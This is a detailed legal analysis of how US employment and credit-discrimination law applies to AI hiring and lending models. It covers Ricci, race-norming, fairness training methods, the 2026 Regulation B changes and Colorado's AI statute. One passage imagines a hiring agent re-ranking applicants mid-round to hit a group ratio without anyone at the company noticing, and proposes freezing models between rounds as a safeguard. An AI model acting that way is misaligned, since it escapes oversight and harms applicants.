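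The city's civil service board argued over the results at five meetings. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used them, and others if it did not. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, told the board that he had paid a neighbour to read the study materials onto tape and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day. A consultant who competed with the exams' author suggested that simulated emergencies might produce a smaller gap, but he also called the exams reasonably good. The board split two to two, so the results never took effect. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued.

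### A strong basis in evidence

The lower courts sided with the city, partly because it had discarded everyone's results and promoted nobody. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white. This was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification, and good intentions did not change that.

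The plaintiffs wanted the Court to hold that avoiding disparate impact never justifies disparate treatment, or at least justifies it only when the employer is actually violating the disparate-impact rule. Kennedy thought both positions went too far, because Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination and employers who had to be certain of a violation would hardly ever try to correct one. The city argued that a good-faith belief that there was a violation should be enough. Kennedy replied that employers would then drop lawful exams at the slightest sign of disparate impact, which would amount to a quota system.

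He took a middle standard from constitutional cases about government programmes that remedy past discrimination. Before an employer takes race-based action to avoid a disparate impact, it needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for one. A gap in the results alone does not meet this standard, even when one group's pass rate is far below four-fifths of the highest group's. The employer also needs strong evidence that the test is not job-related, or that by using the test it would be refusing an equally valid alternative with less impact.

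New Haven lacked strong evidence either that its exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. Its contract entitled it to a technical report on the exams' validity, but it never requested one. It argued that weighting the written and oral parts 30/70 would have let it consider three Black candidates, but it had no evidence that this weighting was equally valid. It also could not have set up simulated emergencies to test candidates in time. The majority added some protection for employers that use their test results. If New Haven had used its results and then faced a disparate-impact suit, it could have answered that discarding them would have exposed it to liability for disparate treatment.

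Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented for four justices. Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* recounts that Ginsburg saw no disparate treatment, because the candidates had no vested right to promotion and there was substantial evidence that the exams were seriously flawed. She would have asked only whether the city had good cause for its decision. Justice Samuel Alito answered that a jury could still find that the city's real aim was to placate a politically important constituency.

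Because the plaintiffs won under Title VII, the Court did not decide whether a strong basis in evidence would also satisfy the Constitution. The defence also depends on the scope of disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would narrow that liability, so fewer employers could use the defence.

### The ban on adjusting scores

Kennedy drew support from a ban that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 (now 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)). Under it, an employer choosing people for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

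*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) traces the ban on adjusting scores by race to the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the Department of Labor used to refer job seekers to employers. Ranking people by raw score would have produced a large racial gap, so the department converted each score into a percentile within the person's own racial group. A raw score of 300 might place a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. Opponents called this practice race-norming, and Congress banned it.

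An unlawful adjustment remains unlawful even if it improves prediction. Bent imagines a city that finds its written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but not for others, while a field exercise does the reverse. Giving the two parts different weights for the two groups would still break the law, even as part of an otherwise valid affirmative action plan. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests, upholding a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women on the ground that the two standards are equally demanding.

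It is less clear whether the ban covers hiring models. Bent thinks it mostly does not, because Congress wrote "employment related tests" in the ban and the broader "employment practice" elsewhere in the statute. He believes the ban would not cover an employer that interviewed white applicants with a school grade average of 3.0 and minority applicants with 2.75. Kim accepts that a model working from historical data, such as the information on a résumé, may not be a test. But an agent that interviews applicants, or sets them exercises and scores their answers, is testing them in the ordinary sense, so this argument will not help much there. Even where the ban does not apply, an employer can still be liable for disparate treatment under the statute's general rule.

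In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court also applied the ban to a change that would have treated every candidate alike. New Haven could have rounded all scores to the nearest whole number and ranked candidates with the same number together, a practice known as banding. The city said this would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court held that adopting banding after reviewing the results, in order to make minority scores look higher, would have violated the ban, and said that changing the weights to 30/70 could well have violated it too. A uniform rule can therefore be unlawful if an employer adopts it to change a racial result it has already seen.

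### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Someone who claims disparate treatment can show that race was a but-for cause of the decision, meaning that the result would have been different without it. In 1991 Congress also made employers liable when race or another characteristic covered by Title VII was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without that factor avoids damages and some court orders, but it has still broken the law. An applicant who would have ranked too low under any model could therefore win a ruling that race counted against them but still not get the job. Age claims under federal law require but-for causation.

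In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court struck down an extra requirement that some courts had imposed on plaintiffs from majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued after the agency chose a lesbian woman for a post she wanted, then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was an unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote for a unanimous Court that Title VII protects every individual under the same standard.

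*Ames* left the definition of discrimination unchanged, but a white applicant rejected by a race-aware model no longer has to show anything unusual about the employer. The applicant must still connect the rejection to race. Companies can now rely less on such suits failing at an early stage.

### Voluntary affirmative action plans

In two older cases, the Supreme Court let employers consider race or sex under a voluntary affirmative action plan. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held 1.83% of the skilled jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the local labour force. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued and lost. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a public agency promoted Diane Joyce, who scored 73 in her interview, over Paul Johnson, who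 scored 75. No women held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and the Court upheld the promotion.

Under these cases, the employer must be responding to a manifest imbalance in a job category that was traditionally segregated. The plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers, for example by dismissing them or barring them from advancement altogether. If it sets aside a fixed number of places, it must be temporary.

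Neither *Ricci* nor the 2023 Harvard decision overruled *Weber* or *Johnson*, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2015 that *Ricci* had not implicitly overruled them. Under the Second Circuit's reading, an employer that sets up a procedure in advance to open opportunities for a whole group may be following an affirmative action plan, but one that throws out test results because of their racial composition has to meet the *Ricci* standard.

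Even so, a company would be unwise to build a hiring model that depends on these precedents. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the purpose of Title VII in *Weber*, but in *Ames* it stressed the statute's text, which protects "any individual". A white plaintiff could use those words to challenge a voluntary affirmative action plan. A public employer would also need to satisfy the Constitution, which now leaves very little room for racial preferences.

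### Whether training with group data is discrimination

Ho and Xiang predict that courts will treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, though their prediction mainly concerns government bodies. They reject the defence that race is only one of many inputs to a model. Michigan's undergraduate points system failed in court even though it also counted grades, test scores and essays.

Ho and Xiang would instead justify these methods through the cases on government contracting, which have allowed explicit racial adjustments when a public body has strong evidence of its own past discrimination. Analysts would estimate how much of a racial gap the body had caused and correct the model by that amount. Ho and Xiang concede that this leaves much bias in place because, for example, an agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's records can hardly claim responsibility for the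 company's past decisions. Kim adds that few agencies will collect proof of their own discrimination, because doing so invites lawsuits. The *Vitolo* ruling on restaurant relief has since required evidence of specific intentional acts, which makes this justification even harder to use.

Bent considers an employer that tells its developers to find good employees subject to a limit on the racial gap. He thinks a court would find the intent that disparate treatment requires, as the Supreme Court did in the New Haven case, because a person gave that instruction. Causation would be easy to prove in principle. The rejected applicant's expert could remove the limit, rerun the program and see whether the applicant gets the job.

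Bent doubts that this employer could use the *Ricci* defence, because a model that predicts job performance is probably job-related, and a fairer model that predicts slightly less well may not count as an equally valid alternative. He turns instead to *Weber* and *Johnson*, where a technology company could point to the historical exclusion of women from its jobs. Bent would extend the doctrine to other employers whose unadjusted model would probably produce a gap large enough to start a disparate-impact case. He found support in the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines as they stood in 2020, but the extension is his proposal for how courts should develop the law.

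Kim thinks both papers begin with the wrong question, because an employer needs a defence only if it has discriminated, and employers lawfully take race into account in many ways. For example, when one employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, a federal appeals court held that facing more competitors was not a legal injury to white men.

Kim's main argument is that a rejected applicant cannot easily show that attention to race was the reason, because there is no correct model to compare against. Developers must decide what makes a "good employee", which records to use and what kind of model to train, and none of these decisions has a single correct answer. Predictions also depend partly on chance. She cites experiments by the computer scientists Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson in which removing one person from the training data changed the predictions for other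 people, affecting up to 7% of the data in some settings.

Kim's argument works well when developers considered group results from the start. It is less convincing when they first trained an ordinary model, recorded whom it would select and then changed it, because the applicant can point to the abandoned model as an obvious comparison. The motivating-factor rule also makes such a comparison less necessary. Kim then has to maintain that race influenced the design of the selection rule but not the decision about the applicant. Justice Antonin Scalia attacked that distinction in his *Ricci* concurrence. He wrote that intentional discrimination still occurs, "just one step up the chain", when an employer designs its hiring practices to reach a racial quota.

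### Four designs for one hiring model

Suppose a company trains a model on the records of 1,000 past employees, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and uses it to choose applicants for interview. The model selects too few applicants from group B, and the company considers four remedies. The table shows how the three papers' arguments apply to each.

| Design | Does the finished system use an applicant's group? | Ho and Xiang | Bent | Kim |
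|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific cut-offs | Yes | Affirmative action | Illegal for tests; otherwise needs a valid plan | Probably illegal if used to fix group shares |
| Reweighted training data | No | Probably affirmative action | Probably needs a valid plan | Lawful if it repairs faulty data |
| Fairness term in training | Usually not | Probably affirmative action | Probably needs a valid plan | Uncertain; depends on the reasons for it |
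| Choice between finished models | No | Not ruled out by *Ricci* | Probably lawful at the design stage | Probably lawful |

With group-specific cut-offs, the company might require a score of 70 from members of A and 64 from members of B. An applicant who scores 66 gets an interview only if they belong to B. Of the four designs, only this one always allows a change in a person's group alone to change their result. If the score comes from a test, the 1991 ban prohibits this design.

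Reweighting changes how much each past employee counts in training. The model still scores all applicants the same way, so two with identical records get identical scores. Suppose supervisors rated 300 of the 600 employees in group A as good, or 50%, but only 100 of the 400 in group B, or 25%. Under a standard method, each highly rated employee in B counts as 1.6 people and each other employee in B as 0.8. In A, each highly rated employee counts as 0.8 and each other employee as 1.2. Both groups then have a 40% rate of good ratings in the training data, so the model is less likely to give lower scores for traits that are common in B.

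Whether reweighting is lawful may depend on why the ratings differed. Kim describes supervisors who consistently rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. She argues that a developer may remove those ratings, because white applicants have no right to benefit from them. The same reasoning would support weights that offset a bias the company has measured. If the ratings were accurate, the weights would serve only to equalise the groups, and a court could see that as racial balancing.

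A fairness term makes the gap between groups part of what the training process tries to minimise. The developer tells the program to find the rule with the lowest value of

error + λ × gap,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Imagine that one rule has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 15 percentage points, while another has an error rate of 21% and a gap of 5 points. If λ is zero, the program picks the more accurate rule. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 0.23 and 0.22, and it picks the one with the smaller gap. The tipping point is a λ of 0.1.

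Bent compares a limit on the group gap to a very fast computer search that tries one neutral model after another and discards each that fails the four-fifths rule. He warns that opponents could call the result a quota. Kim, citing the computer scientist Zachary Lipton and colleagues, notes that a powerful model can treat people differently by group through proxies, so a rule that looks uniform may act much like a bonus for B. She advises designers to have a substantive reason for each change, such as unreliable data, because a model that simply aims at proportional results is easier to attack. Under some versions of the limit, the model also receives each applicant's group when it scores them, which brings back the problem with separate cut-offs.

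Choosing between finished models is the easiest of the four to defend. Suppose two models are each right about 80% of past employees, but one has an impact ratio of 0.70 and the other 0.85, and the company adopts the second. An employer that refuses an equally valid alternative with less impact can lose a disparate-impact case, so it would be strange if adopting one also violated Title VII. Scalia's objection still applies, since the company looked at racial results when it chose. But the *Ricci* majority, which Scalia joined in full, said that employers may consider how to design a test fairly for people of all races before they give it.

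Any of the four remedies can result in someone losing an interview. With separate cut-offs, the company can identify the people who lost one because of their group. The other three change the rule for everyone, so some members of B may do worse and some members of A may do better. This supports Kim's claim that the rule does not simply prefer one group, but that argument will not help a company whose records show that it kept adjusting the rule until B reached a chosen share.

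### Before and after the scores

Changing a test or selection model can be lawful if the employer does it before scoring anyone, but the same change can be disparate treatment if made afterwards. In *Ricci*, the candidates had prepared for months under rules that New Haven had announced, and the city knew who stood to gain and lose when it abandoned those rules. Kim reads *Ricci* as a case about that reliance, and Ho and Xiang agree that it may not prevent developers from refining a model before or after they put it into use. A later case supports them. Buffalo replaced a promotion exam partly to get more racially balanced results, and a white candidate who missed promotion sued, citing *Ricci*, and lost.

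Bent agrees that an employer may stop using a biased model, but he distinguishes this from repairing the model with a calculation that uses race, which *Ricci* did not clearly approve. Reliance also matters less in the opinion than in Kim's account. The U.S. Supreme Court said the injury arose only "in part" from the candidates' expectations, and the majority had already found disparate treatment before it discussed them. Its objection to banding was likewise based on the order of events and the city's reason for acting.

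This matters for hiring models because applicants rarely study for them. A company can say that nobody relied on its old model, but it may still know exactly whom a change would help. A company that compares two models on last year's applicants and picks one before the next vacancy opens is designing a procedure. Switching models after scoring 500 current applicants, in order to raise an impact ratio of 0.6, is close to what New Haven did.

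An agent could make that switch without anyone at the company noticing. For example, one told to keep the impact ratio above 0.8 may count each day's selections by race and re-rank the remaining applicants. The company can reduce this risk by freezing the model before a hiring round begins, letting the agent measure group results during the round, and making any changes only between rounds.

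## Protected attributes in US credit scoring

Federal rules have governed what US lenders may include in a credit-scoring system since the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, mainly to stop lenders discriminating against women. It initially covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011 and changed three parts in April 2026.

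### What a score may contain

ECOA forbids discrimination on these grounds in "any aspect of a credit transaction", not only in scoring. An AI agent that handles loans must also ignore an applicant's race when it decides which documents to request, what interest rate to offer or how soon to chase a late payment. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which made the April changes, notes that directly considering a protected attribute while evaluating an application is typically disparate treatment. A lender therefore cannot give its model race or sex as an input, even if doing so would improve its predictions of repayment.

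A lender may lawfully ask about some protected attributes for limited purposes. For example, it may ask about marital status to work out what rights it would have if the borrower stopped paying, but not to judge whether the borrower is creditworthy.

The statute treats age more leniently. A lender may use age to predict repayment if its scoring system is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". To meet this standard under Regulation B, the lender must build the system from data on past applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and recheck it periodically. Even then, the lender may not count age against an applicant aged 62 or over, whom the regulation defines as elderly.

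Suppose a scorecard gives 5 points to applicants under 30, 12 to those aged 30 to 44 and 20 to those aged 45 to 61. The law allows these differences, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 20 points, even if repayment data would justify fewer.

Regulation B classes any system for evaluating credit applicants as "judgmental" unless it is a statistically validated credit scoring system. A lender using a judgmental system may consider age only to assess another factor relevant to creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last. A language-model agent that reads a loan file and gives an opinion would probably count as judgmental unless the lender had validated it on repayment data.

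### Special purpose credit programmes

ECOA also contains an explicit permission to favour disadvantaged groups. A lender may turn someone away from a special purpose credit programme because that person is outside the group it serves. Congress allowed three kinds of programme:

- those that a law expressly authorises for economically disadvantaged people
- those that a nonprofit runs for its members or for economically disadvantaged people
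- those that a for-profit lender offers "to meet special social needs", under standards that the CFPB sets

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) quotes a Senate committee, which wrote in 1976 that the statute "permits and encourages 'affirmative action' type credit programs".

Under the old Regulation B, a for-profit lender could limit a loan program to people who shared a characteristic such as race, national origin or sex, and could ask applicants about it, if a written plan identified the group and set out the lending standards. The group had to consist of people who would probably be denied credit under the lender's ordinary standards or get it on worse terms. For example, a bank whose ordinary model rejected most women with small businesses could open a loan fund for them and have an AI agent check each applicant's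 sex.

Since 21 July 2026, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join such a programme, so the bank would have to close that fund or redesign it. It could, for example, reserve the money for firms without collateral, but men would then qualify too. For-profit programmes may still select by other protected attributes, such as age. But according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critique by the National Consumer Law Center, the lender now needs evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of that attribute without the programme. The centre thinks this burden practically eliminates for-profit programmes. The requirements for nonprofits and for programmes authorised by law did not change.

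The CFPB also withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing these programmes, calling the guidance "now outdated", as reported in Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

The April rule gives lenders more freedom before anyone applies. Regulation B used to forbid acts that would discourage people, because of a protected attribute, from applying, and regulators used it against lenders that avoided Black neighbourhoods when they opened branches or advertised. The ban now covers only statements and images that a lender knows, or should know, would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging everyone else. An agent that chooses who sees a loan advertisement therefore faces looser limits under this part of the regulation than one that scores applications. The CFPB conceded that, as a result,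 some consumers may not learn about every lender's products.

### The end of the effects test

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also contained an "effects test", which applied the disparate impact doctrine from employment law to lending. The April rule deleted the test and added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for it.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute. Employment law forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and housing law forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court has interpreted both phrases as referring to consequences. ECOA, by contrast, only forbids lenders to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" a protected attribute. The Federal Reserve had relied on committee reports from the 1970s, in which members of Congress endorsed the Supreme Court's 1971 employment decision as a guide to credit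 cases. The CFPB thinks those reports cannot create a liability missing from the text. It also worried that the effects test led lenders to consider protected attributes when designing policies, and to avoid new policies that might have expanded access to credit.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, reached the same conclusion on 12 June 2026, three days after its opinion on employment. In 2018 it had informally advised the CFPB that ECOA could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. The office says its view changed because courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute but now look for the single best reading.

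Opponents of the rule reply that the 1971 decision itself used the words "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact. Their stronger argument concerns a section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans, which forbids discrimination "because of" race and other attributes. The section does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB and the Office of Legal Counsel answer that the section takes its meaning from a neighbouring one that refers to effects, and that ECOA has nothing similar. This answer may be right, since the Court said so little about the home-loan section, but it is a reconstruction of the Court's reasoning.

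The two sides also disagree about a clause on punitive damages that requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Consumer advocates infer that a violation can be unintentional, but the CFPB thinks the clause may distinguish between degrees of intent. Some commenters added that credit, unlike university admissions, is not zero-sum, because a lender can often approve one more creditworthy applicant without rejecting another. Removing an unjustified barrier therefore need not deprive anyone of a loan.

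Earlier court decisions do not clearly settle whether ECOA allows disparate-impact liability. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that found such liability, though with little analysis, and two that only assumed it. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that no appeals court has squarely decided the question.

Everyone agrees that deliberate proxies remain illegal. A lender that marks down certain zip codes because it wants fewer Black borrowers is discriminating intentionally, even though its model never receives anyone's race. But a model may learn from repayment data that the same zip codes predict default, without anyone choosing them for their racial effect. In that case the lender has not violated ECOA as the CFPB now interprets it, even though applicants in those areas may get the same refusals.

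### The lawsuits

On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C. The companies sell fair-lending compliance services, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026), so they have a commercial interest in the effects test. The plaintiffs contend that the rule contradicts the statute and that the bureau failed to respond properly to comments. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule.

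The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which is representing the plaintiffs alongside the Legal Defense Fund. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

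A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation, because judges no longer have to defer to it. Even if the court agreed with the applicant, the lender would have a defence, because ECOA protects lenders who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith.

### How the search works

The effects test gave lenders a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative before a regulator or plaintiff found one. Such alternatives can exist because different models can predict repayment about equally well while approving different people. One model might rely heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history and another on rent payments. If two groups differ more in length of credit history than in how reliably they pay rent, the second model will produce a smaller gap in approval rates.

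A lender takes past loans with known outcomes and sets some aside for testing. It decides how many extra defaults, if any, it would accept to narrow the gap in approval rates between groups. It then trains many models on the remaining loans, varying the inputs and settings but never including race or sex. Next it runs each model on the test loans and counts approvals and defaults by group. It discards the models with too many defaults and, from the rest, chooses the one with the smallest gap. Finally, it checks that model on fresh data, because the best of many models may have done well partly by chance.

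Lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, which makes it difficult to count approvals by race. Mortgage lenders collect this information under federal reporting rules, but many other lenders have to estimate it. A common method uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Analysts can use these probabilities to compare models without making them inputs to any model. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* cites criticism of the method's high error rates for racial minorities. Poor estimates could lead analysts to choose the wrong model.

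Suppose a lender tests its current model and four alternatives on 10,000 past borrowers, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. Each model ranks the borrowers by risk, and the lender counts the safest 7,000 as approvals.

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio | Defaults among the 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4,620 (77%) | 2,380 (59.5%) | 17.5 | 0.77 | 280 (4.0%) |
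| V | 4,560 (76%) | 2,440 (61%) | 15 | 0.80 | 315 (4.5%) |
| W | 4,500 (75%) | 2,500 (62.5%) | 12.5 | 0.83 | 282 (4.0%) |
| X | 4,380 (73%) | 2,620 (65.5%) | 7.5 | 0.90 | 287 (4.1%) |
| Y | 4,200 (70%) | 2,800 (70%) | 0 | 1.00 | 350 (5.0%) |

If the lender accepts a default rate of up to 4.1%, it rejects V and Y and chooses X over W. Group B gains 240 approvals, group A loses 240, and the lender has seven more defaults. At a loss of $5,000 per default, the change costs $35,000, or $5 per approved loan. A lender that refused to accept any increase in defaults would keep its current model, although a difference of seven could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The result of the search therefore depends heavily on how many defaults the lender chooses to tolerate.

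The example fixes the number of approvals to make the models easy to compare. A lender with enough money could instead approve everyone below a certain level of risk, and group B could then gain loans without group A losing any.

### What an outside auditor needs

Some lenders can improve their models more than others. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a graph that plots each model's prediction error against its gap between groups. The best available models form a frontier, along which a developer can reduce the gap only by accepting more error. The further a model is from the frontier, the more it can be improved without that tradeoff. Among the five models above, only V is off the frontier, because W has both fewer defaults and a smaller gap than V. Whether W and X count as alternatives to the current model depends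 on whether a court requires equal performance or only comparable performance.

Outsiders can rarely draw this graph for a real lender because developers often protect their models and training data as trade secrets. Yet a plaintiff in an employment case must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and few could afford to train an alternative to a large commercial model.

Cen and colleagues propose a cheaper way to estimate the frontier. They derive a formula for an upper bound on it, meaning a level of error that the best models should not exceed at each size of gap. An auditor trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to their results and uses it to predict the frontier for models as large as the one in dispute. If the disputed model has more error than the formula predicts for its gap, a better one should exist. The auditor needs four things:

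- test data
- a small sample of the training data
- an estimate of the model's size
- an estimate of how much data the developer used to train it

The defendant would have to supply the last three, but could keep the model itself secret.

In simulations with synthetic data, the formula worked even when the researchers violated some of its assumptions. These tests do not show how much lenders could reduce their gaps in practice. The formula also covers only one measure of fairness, the difference between groups' selection rates, and one measure of prediction error. An auditor can use it to show that a better model probably exists, but it does not produce one that the lender could adopt.

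### Searching when regulators no longer ask

The FTC, which also enforces ECOA, has said it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. Mortgage lenders still have a strong legal reason to search, because the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact in home purchase, home equity and home improvement loans. In January 2026, the housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot repeal the statute or overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

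State law may create similar liability for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A company that uses one model nationwide has to consider the strictest of these laws.

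Lenders can also have a business reason to search. One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders have every incentive to identify unnecessary policies that prevent them from making sound loans. Another commenter predicted that banks would hardly change their fair-lending programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them.

The risk is that a rejected member of group A will sue instead. A lender that switches to model X does so partly because the change will move approvals from A to B. The plaintiff could call this disparate treatment and cite the CFPB's new commentary on proxies, which covers neutral criteria that a lender applies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The plaintiff could also cite the FTC's criticism of "racial balancing", although the FTC was attacking disparate-impact liability, not a lender's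 voluntary choice between models.

The lender can answer that X applies the same rule to everyone, and Kim makes a similar argument about the equivalent choice in hiring. That answer is more convincing if the lender set its tolerance for defaults in advance than if it told an AI agent to keep removing variables until the two groups had equal approval rates.

A mortgage lender that avoids the search is still at risk, because a plaintiff's expert may find model X and use it under the Fair Housing Act to show that the lender could have met the same business need with a smaller gap.

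## Colorado's AI law and the dispute over unequal outcomes

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Senate Bill 24-205 placed duties on developers and on the employers, lenders and other organisations that deploy their products. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026, a month after an AI company challenged it in court.

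The law covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The statute defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age, disability, limited proficiency in English or veteran status. Because the definition included "impact", a company could break the law without meaning to treat anyone differently.

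Legislators also wrote an exemption under which a company did not commit algorithmic discrimination if it used a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

### The suit by xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. xAI argued that developing a model is an expressive act, and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to fit the state's views.

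The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April and made two claims under the Equal Protection Clause. It alleged that Colorado was compelling discrimination by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups, and authorising discrimination by exempting systems that companies use to promote diversity.

The first claim assumes that a company can prevent a disparity only by adjusting its system according to race or sex. Colorado had a reasonable answer, because its definition covered only *unlawful* impact. If an employer could justify a disparity under Title VII, it was arguably not algorithmic discrimination under the state law either. But this answer helps employers more than developers. An employer knows what a job requires and can show that a test measures it, while a developer that sells a general hiring agent may not know which jobs its customers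 will use it for. The developer may therefore find equal selection rates easier to defend than the reasons for unequal ones.

The second claim relies on a broader reading of the exemption than its wording supports. An agent expands the applicant pool when it advertises a job at more women's colleges, but not when it adds points for women in choosing whom to hire. Title VII would forbid adding those points whatever Colorado exempted. The department's better point is that the exemption was one-sided. A company could use an AI system to make its pool more diverse, but the law did not similarly protect other uses of group membership. That asymmetry fits the antisubordination view of equality, which the Supreme Court has been moving away from.

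No court has ruled on either claim. Both Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, and on 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily barred enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

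### Notices in place of a duty to prevent discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and instead requires companies to give people information. It will apply from 1 January 2027 to automated technology that materially influences decisions in much the same areas as before, including essential government services and public benefits.

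An employer in Denver that uses an agent to rank job applicants must tell them so beforehand. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the agent played. The applicant can then ask which system the employer used and what kinds of personal data went into it, and can have factual errors corrected. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the agent.

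She can't demand a correction to the score itself. These duties also don't require the employer to count its selections by group. So she may discover that the agent misread the dates of her last job, but not that it selects people from her group half as often as others.

Developers must describe a system's intended uses, known limitations and the types of data they trained it on. A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. The law also exempts advertising, so fewer duties apply to an agent that decides who sees a job advertisement than to one that ranks the people who respond.

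The attorney general enforces the law. According to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, the bill gives companies 60 days to fix a problem before he acts and creates no new right for individuals to sue. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new statute deals with how courts divide the blame between developer and deployer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the statute also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discriminatory acts.

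The lawsuit has continued even though the law it challenged has not lasted. Under the April order, quoted by Proskauer, another law firm, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. The state may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides that request. It also can't punish companies later for violations during the pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the rules on the 26th.

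Those rules are due by 1 January. If Weiser adopts them that day, xAI will have until 29 January to file, so the new law may be in effect for months before anyone can enforce it. Both equal-protection claims concerned the duty and the exemption in the repealed law, so the main provisions they challenged are probably gone. A challenge to mandatory notices would have to rely more on free speech.

### Griggs and the case against it

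The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Its critics had argued for decades before the Colorado case that liability for unequal outcomes makes people discriminate.

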